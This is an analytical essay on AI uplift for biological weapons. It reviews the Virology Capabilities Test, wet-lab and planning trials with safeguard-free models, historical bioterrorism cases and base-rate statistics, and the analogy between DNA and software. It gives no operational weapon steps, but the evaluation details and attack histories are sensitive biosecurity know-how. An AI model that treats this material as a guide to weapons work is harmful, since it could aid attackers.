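The best-known attempt is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Virologists wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them over several rounds. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks what happened. It might offer ten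 answers, one to five of them correct, and a candidate scores only by choosing all the correct answers and no others.

Under this rule, a random guess would be right about 0.16% of the time, because there are 637 ways to choose between one and five answers out of ten.

To get a human baseline, the researchers gave virologists only questions from areas they considered their own expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access, eWeek reported in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, scored 38.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Moulange says the best teams of experts reached about 40%, so o3's lead over them was small.

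Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran each test ten times on 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. OpenAI and Google have since reported that later models also score far above the expert baseline.

The strict marking may make the gap between o3 and the experts look wider than it is. If every question had ten possible answers and a candidate judged each separately, someone who was right about each answer 86% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). Someone who was right 92% of the time would score about 43%. The real questions vary and the judgements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a modest advantage in judgement can double the score. It also suggests that Moulange goes too far when he takes the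 baseline to mean that experts could not do four out of five things in their own field.

### Can a written test measure an unwritten skill?

By Brent and McKelvey's definition, the test can't measure tacit knowledge, because anything in an answer key is already in words. It measures knowledge that experts could write down but mostly hadn't, because it was too specific for a textbook or because nobody had asked.

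That still matters because many people who thought tacit knowledge would keep novices out had this sort of troubleshooting in mind. Moulange thinks the result refuted the claim that such barriers could never fall. He says it changed some minds considerably, but he still meets security experts who call tacit knowledge a huge barrier and have never heard of the test.

Models can now answer some questions about photographs of failed experiments better than most virologists, which counts against one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's predictions. Her example of tacit knowledge is the biologist who says that cells look happy but can't explain what that means. When the podcast's host asked her about a machine that could examine a dish and report whether the cells were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture this kind of judgement. The models apparently learned from examples, as Polanyi's doctors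 did, without anyone listing the signs for them.

However, the person who writes a test question has already noticed that something is wrong, chosen the details that matter and taken a clear picture. A novice has to notice the problem and describe it well enough for the model to help. Moulange acknowledges that the test also cannot cover physical skills, such as how to hold a pipette.

The virologists who scored 22% do this kind of work for a living. If they can run successful experiments with that score, a high score isn't necessary for success, and twice the score need not mean twice the ability in a laboratory. Perhaps they would have done better with the dish in front of them and a week to try things out. Their teams' much higher scores suggest that they also depend on one another, which is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about communal knowledge, though a team has more people who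 might know the answer.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier set of questions about dangerous knowledge, makes a more modest case for written tests. It accepts that equipment and materials may be the real obstacle, but argues that automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories could weaken it, which would make knowledge matter more. On this view, a high score shows that the knowledge barrier has weakened, but wet-lab trials are needed to find out whether the other barriers remain.

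### What sceptics concede about automated laboratories

If machines did the physical work, an attacker might not need hands-on skill. Olvera thinks tacit knowledge is a real barrier today but does not expect it to last. Engineers can tune an automated system until it handles a particular material as carefully as an experienced scientist, and AI can watch a person work by video and correct them. Drug companies and well-funded laboratories already run automated systems, although experts have to recalibrate them for each new procedure.

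Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise transferable in ways it isn't now. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how soon this will happen.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes less. She does not rule out that AI could contribute to a biological weapon, and she agrees that a tool that made the work even 10% easier would matter. But she expects that people will always be needed somewhere in the process, because new machines create problems that only someone with experience can diagnose. She cites Iraq and Libya, which both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their delivery crates because nobody knew how to use them. The example would be less reassuring if an AI system could explain how to use the machine,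 or if a company ran the machine and the customer only sent instructions.

In that last case, an attacker would have less need for hands-on skill than for a laboratory willing to do the work. Olvera doubts that any legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, but she says this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place.

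## What have trials of people using AI shown?

Written tests assess the model alone, so researchers have also run trials comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In most trials, participants have only written plans or answered questions, which is cheaper and safer than putting beginners in a laboratory.

The early trials found little effect from using AI. In 2024 RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with chatbots from the summer of 2023 and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's study that year tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students'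 by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues took these two small comparisons as a sign that LLMs added little.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with newer models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and say it contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But one unusually able participant can change the average a lot in groups this small.

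### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial in a wet lab took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using LLMs, then worked for 39 four-hour sessions.

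The LLM group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Neither group received instructions or teaching. Participants were given a goal and had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

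Five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them were "core" tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was a harmless one that cannot reproduce on its own. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring genetic material. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

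| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. Four people with LLMs and five people without them finished all three core tasks.

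The LLM group did a little better on most other measures. On average its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the LLM group managed that task, against 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group was ahead on 21 of them. (That sounds more decisive than it is, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent.)

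### Why nine successes leave so much open

In the trial, people with LLMs were 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks as people without. If one of the successes had been in the LLM group instead of the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23, and the main reported result would have been that AI helped. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. If AI made no difference and 6% of novices finished either way, a group of 77 would have four or five successes on average, but could easily have as few as one or as many as nine.

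The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Far fewer participants succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would finish, and outside forecasters also expected higher rates than the trial produced. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

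To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. This gave them far more successes to work with, because most people managed the warm-up and many managed to grow cells. The model treats the tasks as related, so what happens in one task informs the estimate for the others. It estimates that LLMs made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

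By this estimate, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at least slightly. No effect and a doubling are both still possible, but a fivefold or tenfold effect is very hard to reconcile with the data. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than a preregistered one.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, which fits the idea that watching somebody do the work teaches more than reading about it. Over the weeks, people with LLMs came to think less of them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that AI would have helped. Four in ten of the LLM group never gave a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

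In the internet group, which had neither AI nor a teacher, 55% learned to grow cells to the required standard, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues say they had anticipated. Biologists normally learn this skill from a mentor, and it includes judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the result is awkward for people who stress tacit knowledge.

Participants did far worse at assembling DNA, and the models may have been the cause. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

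Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND project that reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine, a puzzle that a computer can solve. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used an unsuitable method.

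Of the original 56 people, 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded in the lab. The success rate was 41% among people with a workable plan and 21% among all 56.

The 41% success rate is probably higher than it would have been if everyone had received correct advice, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful workers. Hands-on skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. But about half of those who attempted the task had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

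Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Nobody has yet shown that novices do better as a result. If bad advice was the main obstacle, repeating this task with current models should make that clear. If all 60 people started with a workable plan and 41% of them succeeded, about 25 would succeed instead of 12. A number still near 12 would suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

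An earlier and much smaller wet-lab trial also found that AI gave poor practical advice. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear, and the paper's total for the control group after a second attempt doesn't match its description of what happened. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

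### A fourfold gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology questions and computer tasks, with no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, either with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

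The bottom of that interval is about as high as the top of Active Site's. Both trials used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. The tasks differed more. A person answering a question can copy a correct answer from the model, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the procedure it describes. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing or prompting LLMs, which may have helped them.

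The multiple is a poor measure of how good the novices became. Novices with LLMs scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, while experts scored 22%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

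The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some people evidently ignored good advice or didn't know how to ask for it, even when they only had to choose an answer. People probably made no better use of the models in a laboratory, where they also had to describe what they were seeing.

### Plans written with newer models

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, describe their planning trial as one of the largest studies so far of uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trial used a model that had not yet been released and had 527 non-expert participants. The 139 who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a lone attacker with little money, and specialists rated the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

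In this trial, a gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an earlier one. The model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not in biology, where its effect was the weakest of the four fields. A real but modest benefit could have failed such a strict test. Still, the biology plans did not improve much even though this was a trial on paper with a recent model, so the disagreement between trials is not simply due to some testing written plans and others testing laboratory work.

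Trained biologists seem to have gained more. Anthropic ran two trials for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, one in which participants wrote a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Two published summaries give different scores, but both show a large gain. One gives 0.64 out of 1 for biologists with AI and 0.37 for those with the internet alone, while *Section 2*, a third-party guide to the card, gives a range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68.

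The protocols still had serious faults. *Section 2* reports that people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and that nobody produced a complete protocol. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The lower figure for Mythos Preview suggests progress, but a difference of one error may be noise, since people made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. In the other trial, no plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

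### Two readings of the same results

Olvera reads the evidence sceptically in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She accepts that AI is useful for research and planning, but notes that fewer than 8% of either group in Active Site's trial finished the basic laboratory work, which involved a virus simpler than influenza and no attempt to release anything. She adds that a weapon requires many steps in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has a less than 1% chance of working, and she argues that the odds will stay extremely low even if an LLM helps with some of the steps.

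Her arithmetic holds if AI helps with only a few steps. Suppose AI makes success at a step 1.4 times as likely, close to the estimate of Hong and colleagues, raising the chance from 50% to 70%. If it does this for two of the seven steps, the chance of completing all seven rises from 0.8% to 1.5%. If it does this for all seven, the chance rises about tenfold, to 8%. A modest effect on each step can therefore have a large effect on the overall chance of success, so a sceptic's argument from the number of steps works only if AI is useless for most of them. The trial does not settle whether it is, because it left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and everything after production.

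AI-safety researchers tend to emphasise how quickly the evidence goes out of date. The participants had four hours of training and used models from mid-2025, and the small gains at almost every step could be an early sign of larger ones. In its account of the computer-based study, Scale AI says that years of study in biology can sometimes be "approximated in hours with an LLM". That goes beyond what the study measured, since biologists also spend those years learning to do experiments. Hong and colleagues, who are more careful, warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, but also conclude that high scores on written tests may overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

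Righetti, a senior author of the trial, partly agrees with both readings. In his account for METR, he says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also thinks trials like this one may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it and people outside the trials may spend months building better tools around it.

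That seems about right for mid-2025 models. They did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months, and anyone who had expected that from their test scores should have changed their mind. The trial is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, because wrong advice caused some of the failures and newer models reportedly give better advice.

### Who and what remain untested

No public trial seems to have compared skilled people with and without AI in a wet lab. This is a serious gap, because skilled people may benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a precise question. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, though both gains could have been due to chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill in what they don't know. But skilled people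 already know much of what they could learn from a model, so they may have less to gain.

Developers have had to make this judgement without such a trial. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The published wet-lab trials did not test that claim, because all their participants were novices.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

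No one has published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for models released in between. The plan depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, so he accepts that it would not work for an irreversible release.

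## How well do past attacks and weapons programmes predict future ones?

Each trial tests only part of the route to an attack. Past attacks and weapons programmes are the only evidence about the whole route, from the wish to do harm to the number of deaths. Sceptics start their estimates from a base rate drawn from this history, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. How well this works depends on how many cases there are and how closely future attackers will resemble past ones.

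### Five attempts in a century

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) catalogued the illicit use of biological agents since 1900 for the US National Defense University, and he later extended the list to the end of 2000. He examined 54 alleged cases involving terrorists and could substantiate 27. Thirteen of those were threats or hoaxes, and in six more the group had only shown an interest. In the remaining eight, the group acquired an agent, and five of these groups used it or tried to. Carus could confirm that people were harmed in only one case.

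That case involved the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon. In September 1984, members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to make local people too ill to vote in an election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was far more ambitious. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse and came to believe that the cult should hasten it. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993, members released what they believed were biological agents near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Imperial Palace and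 other targets, apparently without harming anyone. Aum then relied on chemical weapons. Peter Bergen, who writes on terrorism, notes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that even its nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed relatively few people (13).

Most of the detail about Aum's biological work comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is based on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row.

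In October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. Slogans in the letters seemed to point to Islamist terrorists. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's biodefence programme, was solely responsible.

States have killed far more people. In *The History of Biological Warfare*, Frischknecht estimates that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly in Japanese attacks on China during the Second World War. The United States ran a programme until 1969 and the Soviet Union until the early 1990s, and both employed leading scientists. In her Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they are the only two states that succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited. This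 is hard to reconcile with the deaths in China unless "success" means developing a dependable military weapon, which a programme can fail to do and still kill a great many people.

### What sceptics infer

Sceptics argue that if Aum, a cult with trained scientists and millions of dollars, could not hurt anyone with biological weapons in several years of trying, most other groups will fail too. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reviewed the roughly 25 years since Aum's attempts and rated the current threat as very low. He also cites al-Qaeda, which paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to buy what it needed. The microbiologist failed, and the man in charge of the work had experience only as a medical technician. Bergen adds Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City,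 but produced only crude chemical weapons.

A group might avoid these difficulties if a state gave it a finished weapon. Bain and Cirincione (2006) knew of no state that had helped terrorists obtain biological weapons. Leitenberg (2018) knew of no staff or materials that had reached terrorists from any of several state programmes, including the Soviet, Iraqi and South African ones.

Earlier warnings have also been wrong. After 2001, several public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but this did not happen. Leitenberg criticises the official risk assessments of that period because they assumed the attackers already had a high-quality weapon. Analysts ran millions of simulations with different winds and temperatures but did not ask who could have made the weapon.

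### How little a few failures can prove

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance, p, of causing mass deaths, and that one attempt does not affect another. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is reasonably compatible with n failures, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, for example, one could be 95% confident that p was below 1%. The shortcut is too rough for very small numbers, so the table solves the equation exactly, using Carus's cases. None of them caused confirmed mass deaths. (The Polish resistance, one of the five groups that used an agent or tried to, claimed to have killed 200 Germans during the Second World War, but Carus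 found no confirmation.)

| Cases counted as attempts | Number | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All substantiated terrorist cases, including hoaxes | 27 | 11% |
| Groups that acquired an agent | 8 | 31% |
| Groups that used an agent or tried to | 5 | 45% |
| Groups that clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people | 2 | 78% |

The first row overstates the sceptics' case because it includes hoaxers, who could not have succeeded. Even the third row favours the sceptics, because of its five groups, only Aum set out to kill the public in large numbers. One of the others dumped contaminated soil as a protest, and another poisoned livestock in colonial Kenya. The other group in the last row, R.I.S.E., hoped to wipe out most of humanity so that it could start afresh.

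These are upper limits, so the next group's chance of success could be well below 45%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five real failures, it gives a one in seven chance of success, or 14%. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is below 1% may well be right, but she has to rely on what she knows about why the groups failed, because five failures are too few to establish a figure that low.

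Counting years instead of attempts gives a tighter limit, because it also reflects how seldom anyone tries. If terrorists have carried out no mass-casualty biological attack since 1900, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.4% on the yearly chance of one. But the experts disagree about much smaller numbers. Before AI, the first of the two imaginary analysts put the yearly chance of a deliberately started epidemic at 0.1%, and the second put it at 0.001%. The chance of getting through 25 years without one is 97.5% on the first estimate and 99.98% on the second, so the absence of such an epidemic since 2001 gives almost no reason to prefer one analyst to the other.

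### Cases nobody counted

Carus calls his list clearly incomplete, and further research changed it a good deal. At first, three of 12 terrorist cases seemed to date from the 1990s. In his 2001 revision, 19 of 27 did, which he took as a sign of growing interest.

Some attacks go unrecognised for years. Carus found that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if the outbreak looks natural. Health officials at first misjudged the cause of the Oregon outbreak, and the first official account of the attack appeared in 1997, 13 years after it happened. When neighbours of an Aum building complained of a smell in 1993, the police took samples but did not test them until after the 1995 subway attack. If Aum had given up before then, its biological programme might still be unknown.

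Missing cases could change the estimate in either direction. One of the five attempts Carus recorded hurt people, a rate of 20%. If another 20 groups tried and failed without anyone noticing, the true rate would be 4%. If instead five more groups made people ill and investigators mistook all five outbreaks for natural ones, the true rate would be 60%.

Catalogues of past attacks probably miss many more failures than successes, because sick people attract investigators and a failed release may leave nothing to investigate. The catalogues therefore probably overstate the share of attempts that succeed and understate the number of people who have tried.

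Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, reports that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or rest on poor evidence. When he checked experts' lists of state programmes for *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017), he identified 18 countries on them that had never had one.

### Was Aum typical?

Much of the sceptical argument rests on Aum, which was a very odd organisation. Its members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they tended to lose interest in a project before solving its technical problems. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, warns against generalising from one case. He thinks Aum failed as much because of its own bungling as because the task was inherently difficult, and that a later group might be less inept.

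But he also calls the failure "over determined". Aum faced several obstacles, and if it had overcome one, another would probably have stopped it. Asahara apparently decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Danzig's findings also support both sides. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Police pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made it shelve its weapons programmes several times. Other secretive groups with a domineering leader could easily have the same problems.

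Danzig was most struck that Aum kept returning to biological weapons despite its mistakes. He compares the threat from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. If he is right, a series of harmless cults is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Bleek similarly suggests treating a failed attack as a possible warning of a more effective one. A group that fails without getting caught can try again, as Aum did, so a catalogue that counts each group once may not show how close a group came to succeeding.

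### Does AI make the record obsolete?

None of these groups had an AI model to consult, but militants have since started to use AI. Bergen describes a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for biological weapons. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person.

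Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have made this argument since the 1980s about one technology after another, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Each was supposed to let untrained people make these weapons. In her account, a lack of expertise and poor organisation held programmes back more than a lack of technology did, as at Stepnogorsk.

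Fear of discovery also disrupted programmes. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum as cases in which the prospect of an inspection or police visit could make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy records. If organisational problems like these explain most of the failures, the historical record remains useful even though the tools have changed.

This is a better argument than counting failures, and much of it would apply to a group like Aum today. A chatbot could have answered some questions Aum's scientists could not, but it would not have made Asahara's lieutenants honest with him or removed their fear of a raid.

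But the comparison with earlier technologies isn't perfect. CRISPR gave biologists a new tool without making it usable by anyone else, whereas an LLM offers advice, which is closer to the expertise that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says was missing. AI may also let one person do work that used to need several, and a lone attacker has no subordinates to mislead him. The Norwegian bomber of 2011 avoided organisational problems by working alone, though he was making explosives, not a biological weapon. The false alarms about earlier technologies are also a small sample.

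Bergen presents the history of terrorists and weapons of mass destruction largely as one of hype, but concludes that AI could make the danger real. One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry instead of politicians. This is weak evidence about what attackers can do, because it concerns only who is giving the warning.

### Which side do the anthrax letters support?

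Leitenberg calls the letters the "one outstanding exception" to his reassuring history, and complains that few analysts include them when discussing terrorists. Olvera counts them as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

If the FBI is right about Ivins, sceptics can say the letters confirm their view that an attacker needs expertise and access to laboratories. He was one of the country's leading specialists, and his job gave him access to secure laboratories. Even so, the letters killed only five people. Bergen points out that the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 with no training from any terrorist group.

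However, the number of deaths is a poor measure of what Ivins could have done, because he sent only small quantities of anthrax. The letters are also evidence against the idea that a biological attack needs a large organisation. According to the FBI, one man acting alone killed people with a biological weapon, which Aum had failed to do despite its scientists and money, although he got his training and his access to anthrax through a government laboratory.

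Of these advantages, an AI model might give somebody else part of the knowledge but not a job in a secure laboratory. The letters are therefore better evidence about trained insiders than about novices with chatbots, and they are almost the only publicly known attack by an insider.

Experts also disagree about how many insiders there are. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes, a different task from the one Ivins faced. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. If the higher estimate is right, thousands of people have been able to attempt such an attack. The lack of attacks would then be better evidence that very few of them want to than that the work is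 too hard.

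## Does biological engineering advance as fast as software?

How long the historical record stays useful depends partly on how fast biology is changing. AI-safety researchers have watched software improve within months, and many expect biological engineering to improve at a similar speed. Many biosecurity specialists think progress is still limited by the time experiments take, which can't be rushed.

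### DNA as code

A strand of DNA is a long sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Cells follow this sequence to make proteins. Scientists can read DNA into a computer file, edit the file and pay a company to make DNA with the new sequence, so the file can seem like source code and the cell like the machine that runs it.

Synthetic biology, a field that emerged at the start of this century, took the comparison further. Its founders wanted to make biology easier to engineer. They hoped people would pick standard parts, short pieces of DNA with known functions, from a public registry and combine them as programmers combine ready-made code.

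Biological engineers work in a cycle. They design a DNA sequence, build it and put it into cells, test what the cells do, and learn from the result what to change in the next design. Programmers do much the same, but they can often build and test a change in seconds. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the US Department of Defense commissioned, finds that of these steps, AI helps most with design and, to a lesser extent, with learning from results.

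The analogy implies two separate predictions. The first is that the best laboratories will advance as fast as software. The second is that everyone else will benefit almost immediately, because a program that runs on one computer usually runs on another.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Cells take days or weeks to grow before anyone can test them. The same sequence may behave differently in another kind of cell, or in the same kind of cell in another lab. A programmer can go through a failed program line by line, but a biologist often can't tell whether an experiment failed because of the design, the materials, the cells or her own technique, and every measurement she makes to find out costs money.

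Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, give examples from iGEM, a competition in which student teams build biological systems from a registry of standard parts. A researcher who followed two teams in 2009 saw them go through many cycles of failed experiments. Many parts did not work reliably, and a part's standard description did not guarantee that another laboratory would get the same result.

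Jefferson and her co-authors, all then at King's College London, list five "myths" about synthetic biology and weapons, meaning misleading assumptions that shape policy. They do not claim that there is no threat. The first myth is that the field is removing the need for skill. They respond by comparing it to aircraft engineering. Engineers assemble aircraft from thousands of well-understood parts, but few members of the public could build one and fly it. Standard parts can make some of the work routine without removing the need for specialists, teams and expensive equipment.

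Jefferson and colleagues also call it a myth that synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens. In the two experiments most often cited as evidence, on mousepox and bird flu, nobody designed the dangerous result. The mousepox result was a surprise, and the bird flu researchers failed to design the virus they wanted and let natural mutations produce it. Soviet weapons scientists also found that improving one property of a bacterium tended to weaken another, which meant more rounds of slow work. Fixing one software bug can also cause another, but programmers usually find out the same day.

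Kathleen Vogel, a social scientist and biochemist, had criticised the broader thinking behind these assumptions. In *Framing biosecurity* (2008), she argued that policy after September 2001 relied on a dominant picture of a "biotech revolution", which drew attention away from other factors that matter in judging the threat. She tested this picture in a 2014 study by interviewing specialists about their daily work. *The Devil’s in the Details*, an account of the study from her university, NC State, contrasts the "revolution" view, that others can easily repeat a published result with the information and materials, with an "evolution" view, that they also need tacit knowledge. Vogel found that even experienced specialists often had trouble repeating results from their own fields, which fits the "evolution" view better.

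This is good evidence against the prediction that advances in biology spread like software. It is weaker evidence about how fast the leading laboratories can move. A result that takes other specialists two years to repeat is still an advance, and a state with its own specialists may be able to wait that long.

The critique is also twelve years old, and AI has weakened parts of it. Models can now often supply some of what articles leave out, such as troubleshooting advice. Newer design tools learn patterns directly from natural proteins and genomes, so they do not depend on the registry's unreliable parts. But experiments are slow whichever design method a laboratory uses.

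### How fast the digital work is moving

Biological engineering would have to advance quickly to match software. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best models solved almost none of them at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year, and over 60% in 2025, though some models had apparently memorised parts of the test. Within a year, the length of programming task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 18 minutes to over two hours. METR, which produces that measure, reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

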